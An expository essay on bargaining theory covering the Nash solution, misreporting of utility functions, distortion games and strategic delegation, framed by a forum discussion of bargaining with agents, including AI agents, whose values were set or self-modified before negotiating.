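# Bargaining with agents whose values were set or changed by someone else

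## The bargaining problem when one side's values were chosen

Bargaining theory studies how parties settle on one of the many agreements that would benefit them all. It usually takes what each party wants as given. But sometimes one party's wants were chosen with the negotiation in mind. A firm can build a software agent to sell its goods and make the agent more attached to them than the firm is. An owner can appoint a representative who hates to sell. An agent that can rewrite itself can change its own wants before the talks begin. In each case, the other side faces a party that sincerely wants what it claims to want, and must decide how much weight to give wants that were chosen this way.

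In a simple example of the problem, a seller owns an item worth 0 to her and 100 to a buyer. Both value money linearly, meaning that each extra unit matters to them as much as the last and neither minds risk. If they trade at price p, the seller gains p and the buyer gains 100 − p, so any price between 0 and 100 leaves both better off than no trade.

Self-interest alone does not determine which of those prices the two sides will agree on. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes the simplest version of the game, in which two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. A 50-50 split is an equilibrium, since neither player would do better by changing only their own demand, but so are 70-30, 80-20 and infinitely many others. A theory needs a further assumption to predict a single split.

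### Utility, disagreement and the Nash solution

The theory starts with the utility function, a numerical description of what an agent wants, including how it ranks gambles between outcomes. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain how to measure one. They assign the agent's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and holding a lottery ticket that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise.

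The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, so multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the agent's values unchanged. An alteration to those values has to change some choice the agent would make, even if only a choice between gambles.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal. If the sale fails, the seller keeps an item worth 0 to her and the buyer keeps his money, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Trade at any price from 0 to 100 is Pareto optimal, since changing the price only shifts money from one side to the other, but walking away is not. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome from the sides' utility functions and the disagreement point.

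John Nash proposed in 1950 that a reasonable rule should have four properties:

1. Rewriting either utility function in an equivalent form, with a new zero or a new unit, does not change the agreement.
2. The agreement is Pareto optimal.
3. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same amount.
4. Striking out possible agreements that the rule would not have picked anyway does not change what it picks. (The usual name is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

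He proved that exactly one rule has all four. Write x₁ and x₂ for the utilities the two sides get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, no worse than disagreement for either side, that maximises

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

the product of the two gains. In the sale the product is p × (100 − p). It is zero at either end of the range, 2,400 at a price of 60, and reaches its peak of 2,500 at a price of 50. The two sides split the gain equally.

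The price of 50 does not depend on the more disputable properties. Rasmusen points out that Pareto optimality and symmetry are enough to give an equal split when the players have the same utility function and are dividing a fixed amount; the other two properties matter in lopsided cases. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule, which picks the Pareto optimal outcome that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the sale, each side could gain at most 100, so their rule also gives a price of 50.

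Models of the haggling itself also lead to a roughly equal split. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers and the pie shrinks with every refusal. The first proposer asks for slightly more than half, and the other player accepts at once because refusing would shrink the pie enough to cancel any gain from proposing next. In Rasmusen's own model, each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but raises the risk that talks collapse. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the shares back to equality.

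The result also depends on the players' patience and attitude to risk. A more impatient player gets less in Rubinstein's model, and a more risk-averse player gets less in both Rasmusen's model and the Nash solution. If the seller's utility were the square root of the money she received, she would be risk-averse, and the product to maximise would be √p × (100 − p). The price would then fall from 50 to about 33. Someone designing a bargainer could therefore adjust its patience or its attitude to risk, as well as how much it values the item. The sale example changes only how much it values the item, because that is the simplest case.

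The evidence on whether real people bargain as the Nash solution predicts is mixed. Roth and Malouf review an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs of students divided a dollar face to face, and every pair split it evenly. Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. The Nash solution predicts 30 chips each, because changing what a chip is worth to one player only changes the unit of that player's payoff. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth one cent and 20 to the other, so each player received 40 cents.

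Roth and Malouf then ran a larger version through computer terminals, with anonymous partners and 184 games. When one player's chips paid three times as much as the other's and both knew it, the player with the less valuable chips got on average about 42 chips more than the partner. When each player knew only the value of his own chips, the pairs divided the chips nearly evenly despite the same difference in pay. So the first of Nash's properties does not describe people who can compare their winnings. This problem does not arise in the sale, because equal gains in money and the Nash solution both put the price at 50. The experiments also give a first sign that beliefs about the other side's stakes affect the bargain, at least among students playing for small sums.

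### A seller who sends someone else

In a variation of this example, the seller still gets nothing from keeping the item, but she builds an agent to bargain for her. She makes the agent actually value the item at 60, so it would rather keep the item than sell it for 59, even with nobody watching. She receives whatever price the agent gets.

The seller is the maker because she set the utility function of the agent, which is a made agent. Her valuation of 0 reflects the original values, and the agent's valuation of 60 reflects its present values. In the theory's terms, she has moved the disagreement point, because failing to sell used to be worth 0 to the bargaining party and is now worth 60.

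If the buyer accepts the agent's values as given, the product to maximise becomes (p − 60) × (100 − p), which peaks at a price of 80. By the agent's values this is an even split, with a gain of 20 on each side. But the maker, who never cared about the item, collects 80 instead of the 50 she would have collected in person. The buyer pays the extra 30, although the item, his use for it and the money are unchanged.

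Should the buyer base his offer on 60 or on 0? The two possible rules have no standard names in the literature, so the names here are only descriptions. Under the present-values rule, a bargainer deals with an agent according to the values it has now, whatever their history, so the buyer uses 60 and pays 80. Under the original-values rule, he deals with a made agent as though it had its original values, so the buyer uses 0 and offers 50.

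If the buyer pays 80, he pays 30 extra because somebody designed the agent to make him pay it. If he insists on 50, the agent will refuse because it prefers to keep the item, and he will lose a purchase that would have left him 20 ahead even at 80. The made agent differs from a seller who falsely claims that the item is worth 60 to her, because she can drop the claim and take the 50 if the buyer holds out, while the agent really does value the item at more than 50.

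### Where the question comes from

The question took this form in the comments on David Udell's *Abadarian Trades*, a post dated 30 June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The comments date from about the same year. The post is part of *Insights from Dath Ilan* (2022), Udell's series of notes on the online serial *planecrash*, and its title refers to Abadar, a god of commerce in that story.

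Udell wrote about how to split the gains from a trade. In his example, a tutor would rather have an hour of leisure than $24, and the lesson is worth $100 to the pupil, so any price from $25 to $99 suits both. He proposed that each trader commit in advance to a notion of fairness. A trader always accepts fair offers, and accepts unfair ones with a probability that falls as they become more unfair, so that the other side never gains on average by asking for more than a fair share. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, supplied the arithmetic. Suppose a fair deal would give each side $10, and the other trader offers one that gives him $15 and you $4. If you accept with a probability just under two thirds, he gets a little less than $10 on average, so he would have done better to offer the fair deal.

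All this assumes that you know what a deal is worth to the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, asked whether a trader could be exploited if it believed whatever utility function the other side announced. Shlomi agreed that vulnerability to lying was a general weakness of rules that pick Pareto optimal outcomes. Kokotajlo wondered whether AI systems might avoid this problem if they could read each other's "original (before strategic modification) utility functions". He then asked what problems would remain if everyone could accurately estimate everyone else's utility function.

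Shlomi raised the difficulty of bargaining with successor agents, which another agent has created, and with agents that have modified themselves. He thought this was similar to the problem of lying about utility functions. He wrote that one has to bargain with a successor "as though it had the utility function of its creator", and with a self-modified agent as though it had its original one. He added that it seemed important to work out what to do when one is unsure how an agent's values have been modified. His comment gives little support for using the creator's or original values beyond the similarity to lying.

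The sale shows why Udell's policy can't be applied without deciding which valuation is right. If the made agent asks for 80 and the right valuation is 60, the price is fair and the buyer accepts it outright. If the right valuation is 0, the seller's side has a fair claim to a gain of only 50, so the buyer should accept with a probability just under five eighths, which keeps the maker's average takings just below 50. The formula for the probability doesn't determine which valuation to use.

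Another commenter, Dagon, raised an objection to the whole approach that has some force here. Dagon argued that committing to a fair split is an attempt to win a race to commit first and does not prevent one. Against a counterpart who has already committed to a different split, it only blocks a trade that would have benefited both. An agent that values the item at 60 is such a counterpart, because building it commits the seller's side to refusing any price below 60.

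Kokotajlo and Shlomi then disagreed about how much of this would remain among agents that can read each other's minds. Kokotajlo was not very worried about honesty because he was most concerned with cases of mutual transparency. Shlomi replied that transparency still left the problem of successors and self-modifiers, since a buyer who inspected the selling agent would find a sincere valuation of 60. He did expect existing bargaining theory to work well if agents could also see each other's histories. Kokotajlo answered that he had that stronger condition in mind. He imagined a French and a Russian AI, each able to reconstruct how the other came to be and to read leaked logs of its thinking through every round of modification. A buyer who can examine only the seller's present mind cannot tell the made agent from an ordinary seller who prizes her property, because the difference lies in their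 histories.

### Creators, earlier selves and accidents

An agent can come to value the item at 60 in several ways, and the buyer's question changes with each of them.

The simplest case is a seller who builds an agent. The seller is separate from the agent, still exists during the bargaining, still holds the original values and receives the money, so it is easy to say who gains from the higher price and by how much. The same is true of a human principal who picks a representative because he is attached to the item, except that she selected his values rather than making them.

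When an agent changes its own values, the maker is its earlier self. Suppose the seller, before meeting the buyer, changes herself so that she values the item at 60. Her earlier self had a reason to do this, because it preferred a sale at 80 to a sale at 50. But that self no longer exists after the change, so a buyer who bargains as if the seller still valued the item at 0 is responding to values that nobody holds. The buyer does this so that people in the seller's former position won't expect to profit from such changes.

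Values can also shift for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The seller may have grown fond of the item, or a developer may have trained an agent for some other task and made it hoard as a by-product. Most human preferences presumably have histories of this kind. Nobody picked the 60 to move the price, so refusing to honour it doesn't discourage anyone from choosing values strategically. But a seller who owns ten agents, each of which came by its values innocently, still chooses the values by sending the agent that prizes the item most.

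An agent whose values were deliberately chosen may bargain exactly like one that acquired the same values by accident, and any maker has reason to pass off the choice as an accident. Shlomi touched on this in an undated comment, under the username toms, about a rock with an unfair offer painted on it. He would refuse the offer, even though no policy of refusal can deter a rock. He argued that there is a tiny chance the rock came from nowhere, but it is far more likely that some process produced the offer and tried to hide its part in it. This inference is a good one for rocks, because writing doesn't appear on them by itself, but it is weaker for agents, which often acquire strange attachments that nobody planned.

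## Lying about a utility function

A seller who wants a price of 80 can go to the talks herself and claim to value the item at 60, instead of building an agent that does. If the buyer believes her, the Nash solution gives the same price of 80, even though she would have accepted anything above 0. Claiming a utility function one does not have in order to change the outcome is called misreporting. Shlomi's reason for bargaining with an agent's original values was that altered values resemble lies, so the strength of the comparison depends on what lies can achieve.

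A false claim can work because a bargaining solution depends on both sides' utility functions, and each side usually has only the other's word for what the other's function is. In the sale, a seller who claims a valuation of r gets a price halfway between r and 100, so each extra unit she claims raises the price by half a unit. If she claims 99, the price is 99.5, and the split looks even because each side gains 0.5 by the claimed values, but she actually gains 99.5.

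To go that far, she has to know what the item is worth to the buyer. If it is worth only 70 to him, a claim of 99 ends the talks, and she loses the 35 she would have gained by being honest.

### Pretending not to mind risk

The seller lies about how good it would be for her to walk away. A bargainer can also lie about her attitude to risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example that reduces to the following. Two people, A and B, divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they fail to agree. B's utility equals his share. A's utility is the square root of her share, so she is risk-averse and values a quarter of the unit for certain as much as a coin toss for the whole.

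A's share is x. If she reports her utility honestly, she gets 1/3, just as the seller with a square-root utility got a price of about 33. If she claims that her utility is linear, like the other side's, the two sides look alike and she gets 1/2. The table also shows the result if she claims that her utility is the cube of her share, as it might be for someone who loved risk.

| A's claimed utility | What the Nash solution gives her | A's true utility | B's utility |
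|---|---|---|---|
| √x (the truth) | 1/3 of the unit | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| x | 1/2 of the unit | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| x³ | a coin toss for the whole unit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, give a condition that explains why the linear claim gets A a larger share. Because the Nash solution maximises the product of the two utilities, it shifts the good towards the side whose utility changes by the larger percentage. Suppose A has her honest share of 1/3 and B gives her another hundredth of the unit. Her share grows by 3%, but her utility, which is the square root of her share, grows by only about 1.5%. B, who had 2/3, loses 1.5% of his utility, so the changes cancel and the Nash solution leaves the shares where they are. Under the linear claim, the same transfer seems to raise A's utility by the full 3%, so the solution shifts more of the good to her until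 she has half.

Claiming a cubed utility backfires because the players can agree on lotteries as well as fixed divisions. If they could agree only on fixed divisions, the claim would win A 3/4 of the unit. But someone with a cubed utility would rather toss a coin for the whole unit than take 3/4 of it for certain, since the coin toss is worth 0.5 to them and 3/4 cubed is only 0.42. B also prefers the coin toss to his remaining quarter. The coin toss is therefore better for both under the claimed utilities, and the Nash solution is the coin toss. A, who actually dislikes risk, ends up worse off than if she had told the truth.

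No other claim about risk would have won her more than half either. Put each player's claimed utility on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole unit. The Nash solution then gives each of them at least 1/2 on their own claimed scale, a property that Gómez credits to the economist Joel Sobel. To see why, suppose an outcome gave B less than 1/2. Adding a small chance that B gets everything would raise his utility by a larger percentage than it lowered A's, so the product would rise, and that outcome could not have been the Nash solution. Since B is honest and linear, his 1/2 means that he expects at least half of the good. A can expect at most the other half, and a risk-averse person does best to have it for certain. (When both claims are linear, a certain half and a coin toss come out equal by the claims. A can break the tie by claiming to be very slightly risk-averse.)

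Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that risk aversion is a disadvantage under the Nash solution whenever players divide things without risk. A player who lies about their utility function therefore has reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than they are.

The advice reverses when the agreement is a gamble that could leave someone worse off than no deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion can then be an advantage. The more a partner dislikes risk, the better the terms she needs to join a venture that might lose her money, so she would gain by exaggerating that dislike.

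Even where boldness helps, only some kinds matter. Rausser and Simon proved that for any bargainer there could be another who is tougher against every opponent yet more averse to nearly every gamble. The exceptions are gambles that might end in a breakdown or something almost as bad. So a liar can admit to being cautious about gambles between good outcomes, as long as she convinces the other side that she isn't afraid of the talks collapsing.

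### Why a different rule would not help

Players can also gain by lying under most of the obvious alternatives to the Nash solution. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2013), a LessWrong post, builds on his earlier picture proof of this. The proof applies to any rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome and treats the players alike when their situations are alike. For every such rule, there is some situation in which a player gains by lying.

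Two players, X and Y, choose among five options or lotteries over them. The proof compares one situation in which Y might lie with another in which X might. Each pair in the table gives X's utility and then Y's.

| Option | Truth when Y is the liar | Truth when X is the liar | Claims in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
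| R | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| T | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If Y's values are reported honestly in the table, the only outcome that is both symmetric and Pareto optimal is Q, which gives each player 0.95. If X's values are reported honestly, it is T, which gives each player 0.55.

In one situation, Y falsely claims that Q is worth only 0.4 to him. In the other, X claims that Q is worth 0.95 to her and S 0.6, when they are really worth 0.6 and 0.4. The two lies produce identical lists of claims, so a rule that depends only on the claims must pick the same outcome in both situations. Because the rule is Pareto optimal, that outcome must be P, Q, R, a lottery between P and Q, or a lottery between Q and R. S and T are ruled out because, according to the claims, some lottery between P and Q is better for both players.

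If the rule picks P, or any lottery between P and Q, Y gains by lying. P is worth 1 to him and Q is really worth 0.95, so any mixture of the two gives him more than the 0.95 he would have got by being honest. If the rule picks Q, R or a lottery between them, X gains by lying. Q is really worth 0.6 to her and R is worth 1, so she gets at least 0.6, compared with the 0.55 she would have got by being honest. These cases cover everything the rule could pick.

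If both players would get 0 without a deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them the same claimed utility here. It picks P with probability 11/31 and Q with probability 20/31, so each player's claimed utility is 19/31, or about 0.61. Y's true utility is 30/31, or about 0.97, so his lie has gained him less than a fiftieth of the distance between his worst and best options. X, who was honest, drops from 0.95 to 0.61, a loss of about a third of the distance between her worst and best options. X loses less under the Nash solution, which picks P with probability 1/6. Y's true utility then rises to about 0.96, and X's falls to 0.79.

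The proof doesn't use the way the players scale their utilities. Stuart_Armstrong pointed out that it doesn't use the disagreement point either, so having an outside authority set that point would not stop the lying. The proof does need Pareto optimality. If the players toss a coin and let the winner choose whatever she likes, she has no reason to lie, but they may miss an outcome such as Q that both would have been happy with.

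### How much a liar can take

Stuart_Armstrong went on to argue that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are as exploitable as they could be, which is more worrying than a gain of less than a fiftieth in a specially built example. A liar who knows the other side's utility function can make either solution select any single option that both sides prefer to no deal. She claims to dislike every other option so much that she would rather walk away, which leaves her chosen option as the only possible agreement. The seller who claims a valuation of 99 rules out every price below 99 in this way.

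The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a little harder to manipulate, because the outcome depends on the most that each side could have gained. The liar has to keep her own maximum unchanged, for instance by claiming to love an option that the other side would never accept. She also has to adjust the value she claims for her favourite option so that it looks like an even split. Armstrong thought this vulnerability was especially bad for this rule, since its appeal was fairness.

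He later extended the argument to all bargaining solutions. If one side is honest, a bargaining rule produces an outcome for each utility function the other side might claim. The liar finds the outcome she likes best and claims the utility function that produces it. Agreeing on a rule in advance therefore only determines which outcomes she can choose from.

This argument applies even to rules that aren't Pareto optimal. But it assumes that the partner is honest, that the liar knows the partner's utility function, and that the outcome depends only on the stated utilities and the disagreement point. It also assumes that nobody checks the liar's claim, for example by inspecting her code or her history. The argument doesn't show that lying always helps, because the honest outcome may already be the best one on the menu. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better outcome by lying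 than by being honest.

An agent may also have few plausible lies to choose from. The seller can take nearly the whole gain from an honest buyer, while A, in the division example, can get no more than half, because the seller can tell lies that A can't. Everybody knows that A prefers more of the good to less and gets nothing if the talks fail, so she can't plausibly say that a 40% share is worse than no deal. She can lie only about her attitude to gambles. Nobody knows how attached the seller is to her property, so the seller can say that she would rather keep it than accept 98. If A could plausibly say that she would find any share below 99% insulting and would rather have nothing, she too could take almost everything.

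Armstrong left open how much damage someone can do with small lies, or by lying to someone whose preferences she doesn't know. In the division example, at least, small lies have small effects. If A claims that her utility is x to the power of 0.55 instead of the true 0.5, her share rises from 0.333 to 0.355. The failed claim of 99 against a buyer whose valuation was 70 suggests that a liar's ignorance gives the other side some protection, but it does so by preventing deals.

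### When both sides lie

All this assumes that the victim is honest. If both players try to force their favourite outcome in the way Armstrong describes, each declares nearly every outcome unacceptable, and the few that one player still accepts are ones the other has rejected. They usually end at the disagreement point. In the sale, the seller says she won't take less than 99, the buyer says the item is worth only 1 to him, and they don't trade.

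Neither side has to claim so extreme a valuation. Suppose the seller and the buyer both claim 70, and they trade whenever the buyer's claim is at least as high as the seller's. The price is then 70. The seller would lose the sale by claiming more and get a lower price by claiming less. The buyer would lose the sale by claiming less and pay a higher price by claiming more. These claims are therefore an equilibrium, and so are matching claims at any other price from 0 to 100. When both sides lie, the sale becomes the simple demand game that Rasmusen describes, and the Nash solution no longer predicts anything about the price.

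Economists have found much clearer results for cases in which players have fewer ways to lie. In what they call a distortion game, each player reports a utility function, a bargaining solution turns the reports into an outcome, and the players judge the outcome by their true utilities.

The earliest results concern players who know each other's ordinal preferences, meaning how each ranks outcomes that involve no risk, so players can lie only about their attitudes to risk. This is a mild assumption when people divide a single good, because everyone wants more of it. Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed this case in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, and Yakar Kannai had studied the version with several goods in 1977. In both studies, nobody can claim to enjoy risk, so each reported utility function has to be concave, which means that each extra bit of a good adds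 no more utility than the last.

Under the Nash solution, each player then has a dominant strategy, which is a report that is best whatever the other player reports. That report is the least concave utility function that fits the player's known ranking, which makes the player appear as willing to take risks as the rules allow. With a single good, this function is linear, so both players report a linear function and split the good equally.

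If A and B play this game, A lies and gets 1/2 instead of 1/3. B has no need to lie, since his true utility is already linear. Gómez objected that the restriction on claims favours the more risk-averse player, who has more room to lie. If both players were equally risk-averse, they would split the good equally whether they lied or not. In both cases, the players' true attitudes to risk no longer affect the split, although the Nash solution was designed to take them into account.

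### Why liars can end up trading as if in a market

Players who divide several goods can also lie about which goods they prefer. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that players then no longer have dominant strategies, because the best lie depends on what the others report. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who divide any number of goods and report concave utility functions. He proved that any outcome they would reach by starting with equal shares of everything and trading at market prices is also an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game, in which they choose what utilities to report. The result holds for the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and a class of others.

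An example shows where the prices come from. Two people divide one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine, and they get nothing if they disagree. Ann truly prefers bread and Ben truly prefers wine. Their true utilities are

- Ann: (bread)^(2/3) × (wine)^(1/3)
- Ben: (bread)^(1/3) × (wine)^(2/3)

Suppose Ben falsely claims to care only about the total quantity, with a loaf worth as much to him as a bottle. The loaf and the bottle together would then be worth 2 to him. The rules that Sobel studied guarantee each player at least half of their own claimed maximum, just as the Nash solution guaranteed half to B. So Ben gets at least 1 unit of bread and wine combined, and Ann gets at most 1, whatever she says. She can have any combination that adds up to 1, such as half of each or the whole loaf and no wine.

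These are the combinations that Ann could get in a market if she started with half the loaf and half the bottle and could swap bread for wine one for one. Ben's false claim in effect sets this exchange rate, because he has told everyone that he will swap a unit of wine for a unit of bread without limit, and the rule gives Ann no way to get better terms.

Now suppose Ann makes the same claim as Ben. By their claims, every division that gives each of them 1 unit in total is equally good, so the rule needs a way to break the tie. In the version Kıbrıs uses, each player proposes a division, and the rule picks the average of the proposals if that average is one of the tied outcomes. Either player can change the result by changing their own proposal. Among the combinations that add up to 1, Ann's favourite is 2/3 of the loaf and 1/3 of the bottle, and Ben's is 1/3 of the loaf and 2/3 of the bottle.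 Together these add up to one loaf and one bottle, so both players can have their favourite, and neither has any reason to change a claim or a proposal.

If both had claimed that bread was worth twice as much as wine, this would not have worked. Ann would have wanted half of each, and Ben would have wanted a quarter of the loaf and the whole bottle. Together they would have asked for one and a half bottles of wine but only three quarters of the loaf. At least one of them would have been disappointed and could have done better by asking for something else. A pair of matching claims is stable only if the implied prices make total demand for each good equal its supply, which is the condition for a market equilibrium.

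If Ann and Ben both claim linear utility functions in equilibrium, their claims must match. Suppose they claim different ones. A Pareto optimal rule will then leave at least one of them with none of one good, because according to the claims, one of them always values that good relatively less. Ann and Ben each truly want some of both goods, so whoever went without one would have done better to tell the truth, and the claims were not an equilibrium. Kıbrıs used this argument to show that whenever all the players report linear utilities in equilibrium, a market could have produced the same outcome. With more than two players, he needed to assume that everyone prefers having some of every good to going without even one.

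Kıbrıs also let the players start with their own goods and keep them if the talks fail. An honest player can then always get at least what his own goods are worth to him, and this replaces the guaranteed half. Players who lie end up trading their starting goods as if in a market, so a player who starts richer stays richer. The equal shares in Sobel's result come from his assumption that nobody owns the goods at first.

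The choice of bargaining solution makes little difference in these equilibria. Ann and Ben's claims imply that moving away from an equal split of the loaf and the bottle would gain nothing, so there is no surplus for the Nash solution and its rivals to divide differently. The real gains come entirely from how the players break ties. Kıbrıs's result holds for every rule that is Pareto optimal and never leaves anyone worse off than disagreement would. In a different setting, Thomson (1984) found in *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms* that all monotonic rules for allocating goods are essentially equivalent to the market once people manipulate them. Sobel (2001) found the same kind of equilibria in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, for any number of people under a rule that puts everyone's utility on a common scale and maximises the total.

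Velez and Thomson (2012), in *Let them cheat!*, came to a similar conclusion about a quite different rule. The rule measures each person's sacrifice by how many of the available bundles that person would have preferred, then makes the sacrifices equal and as small as possible. When people lie about their preferences, the equilibria are exactly the market outcomes from equal shares, provided the goods are normal, meaning that people want more of them as they get richer. If the goods are not normal, other outcomes can also be equilibria.

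So dishonesty does not have to be wasteful. Ann and Ben lie about everything, yet neither could be made better off without hurting the other. But the result is better evidence that this can happen than that it will. It covers only equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility, and Sobel's 1981 paper contains an ordinary example of an equilibrium in which they don't. It also doesn't explain how two people who know nothing about each other's preferences would come to quote the same prices. Kıbrıs suggested that a planner could publish the result or restrict everyone to linear reports, but that would help only where there is a planner.

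Lying can more easily lead to an inefficient outcome when agents bargain over a shared project. Kıbrıs considered interest groups that bargain over how large a public project should be and who should pay for it. If everyone wants some of every good, linear lies lead to an efficient outcome in which each group pays a personal price that matches what a bit more of the project is worth to it. Without that assumption, even two groups can fail to build a project that would benefit both, because each understates the project's value so much that their combined claims don't cover the cost.

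### Claiming to enjoy risk

Crawford and Varian, Kannai, Sobel and Kıbrıs all stop the players from claiming that they like to gamble. This restriction makes sense if an arbitrator can refuse such reports. Gómez saw no reason why someone willing to lie about her utility function would obey the restriction without an arbitrator, and he worked out what happens when it is removed.

In his game the players know each other's rankings, as in Crawford and Varian's, but they can report any attitude to risk. If the two reports together imply that some lottery would be better than the certain divisions, the players toss a coin and the winner takes everything. The players no longer have dominant strategies, and in the division example A can get any share from 1/4 to 1/2 in equilibrium. In general, the efficient divisions that can arise are those that both players, given their true preferences, like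 at least as much as the coin toss.

At the end of the range that is worst for A, B exploits her by claiming to love risk. He reports the utility function 1 − √(1 − y), where y is his share, so that 3/4 of the unit appears to be worth only half as much to him as the whole. The Nash solution guarantees him at least half of his claimed maximum, so every agreement gives him at least 3/4. A can accept the remaining quarter, which is worth 0.5 to her, or bring on the coin toss by making a bolder claim of her own. The coin toss is also worth 0.5 to her, so she gains nothing by resisting. If both had been honest, she would have received 1/3 of the unit.

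If both exaggerate too much, they can end up with the coin flip. Suppose each claims a cubed utility. B's claim then guarantees him about 79% of the unit in any agreement, which leaves A with 21%. That is worth 0.45 to her, less than the 0.5 she expects from the coin flip, so she won't drop her own claim. B won't drop his either, because 21% is worth even less to him than to her. Compared with an equal split, the coin flip leaves B no worse off on average, but it lowers A's expected utility from 0.71 to 0.5.

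Because there are so many possible equilibria, the outcome depends on who commits first. If A can credibly commit first to a claim of linear utility, she can keep half of the unit. If B can commit first to his claim that he loves risk, he can take three quarters. An ordinary statement about one's tastes is not a binding commitment.

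## When it pays to build or become an agent with different values

A buyer can test a seller who falsely claims to value her item at 60 by offering 50 and starting to leave, to see whether she calls him back. He can also watch what she does elsewhere. If she turns down an identical item for 55, she doesn't value such things at 60.

An agent that really values the item at 60 passes both tests, because it lets the buyer leave and would pay 55 for a second item. The maker gets her price of 80, and nobody has told a lie that the buyer could expose.

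### Making a false claim true

The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic among human bargainers in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He observed that true things are easier to prove than false ones, so a bargainer who wants the other side to believe something should try to make it true. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then really be worth only $16,000 to him, so paying $4,000 less for it would leave him no better off.

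A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable contract with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't do it, and he only has to show the seller the contract. The house is still as useful to him as before. The agent the seller made resembles the bet, because its attachment to the item changes which offers it accepts but not what the money is worth to the seller.

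Schelling concluded that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a party that cannot give way leaves the other side to make the concession. He thought union leaders might use this tactic when they persuade their members, before wage talks, that anything much below $2 an hour would be a failure. The leaders then can't settle for $1.60 even if they want to. He also noted that a bargaining agent may have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

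The seller doesn't need an agent with unusual tastes if she can pay an ordinary one to behave as if it had them. *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009) analyses a contract that gives the agent a share of the price if there is a sale and a bonus if the talks fail. Suppose the seller offers 10% of the price, or a bonus of 6 if there is no sale. A sale at 60 would also earn the agent 6, so it bargains as if it valued the item at 60. The resulting price is 80, of which the agent gets 8 and the seller keeps 72.

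The seller can do even better, because the agent's minimum price depends only on the ratio of the bonus to the share. If the agent could earn 5 by working elsewhere, the seller's best contract is a 5% share and a bonus of 5. The agent then won't settle for less than 100. The buyer pays 100, the agent takes 5 and the seller keeps 95. She never pays the bonus, because the talks succeed. In Kirstein's model, the seller profits from hiring an agent as long as the agent's other income is less than half the gain from trade. A later article, Kirstein (2024), *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, again concludes that the best contract is a small share with a high reward for failure, and that it doesn't depend on the agent's bargaining skill.

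The best contract depends on the model of bargaining. Kirstein notes that Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, used Rubinstein's model of alternating offers and found that the agent should pay the seller a fixed sum and keep the whole price. That is nearly the opposite contract, but it also lets the seller get the entire gain from trade.

### When both sides do it

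The buyer can also send a made agent. Let s and b be the values that the seller's agent and the buyer's agent put on the item. The agents trade if b is at least as high as s, and the Nash solution sets the price at (s + b)/2. The buyer and seller still judge the result by their original values.

| Seller's agent (s) | Buyer's agent (b) | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
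| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | no sale | 0 | 0 |

As with two liars' claims, each maker does best by matching the other's agent, since asking for any more would lose the sale. Every matching pair is therefore an equilibrium, and the price can be anything from 0 to 100. (There is also an equilibrium without a sale, in which s is 100 and b is 0. Neither maker can gain by giving way alone, because the only price the other's agent would accept leaves nothing for the one who gives way.)

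Negotiators who lie about their values can recover from a mismatch. If the seller claims a value of 60 and the buyer claims 40, either can back down when the talks stall, and they can still settle at 50. But agents that sincerely hold those values have no price that suits them both, so their makers lose the whole gain of 100 from a sale both would have welcomed.

When both makers can choose their agents' values, the dispute over the price becomes a dispute over which agents to build. There is a range of matching pairs of agents, just as there was a range of possible prices, and the makers still have no way to single one out.

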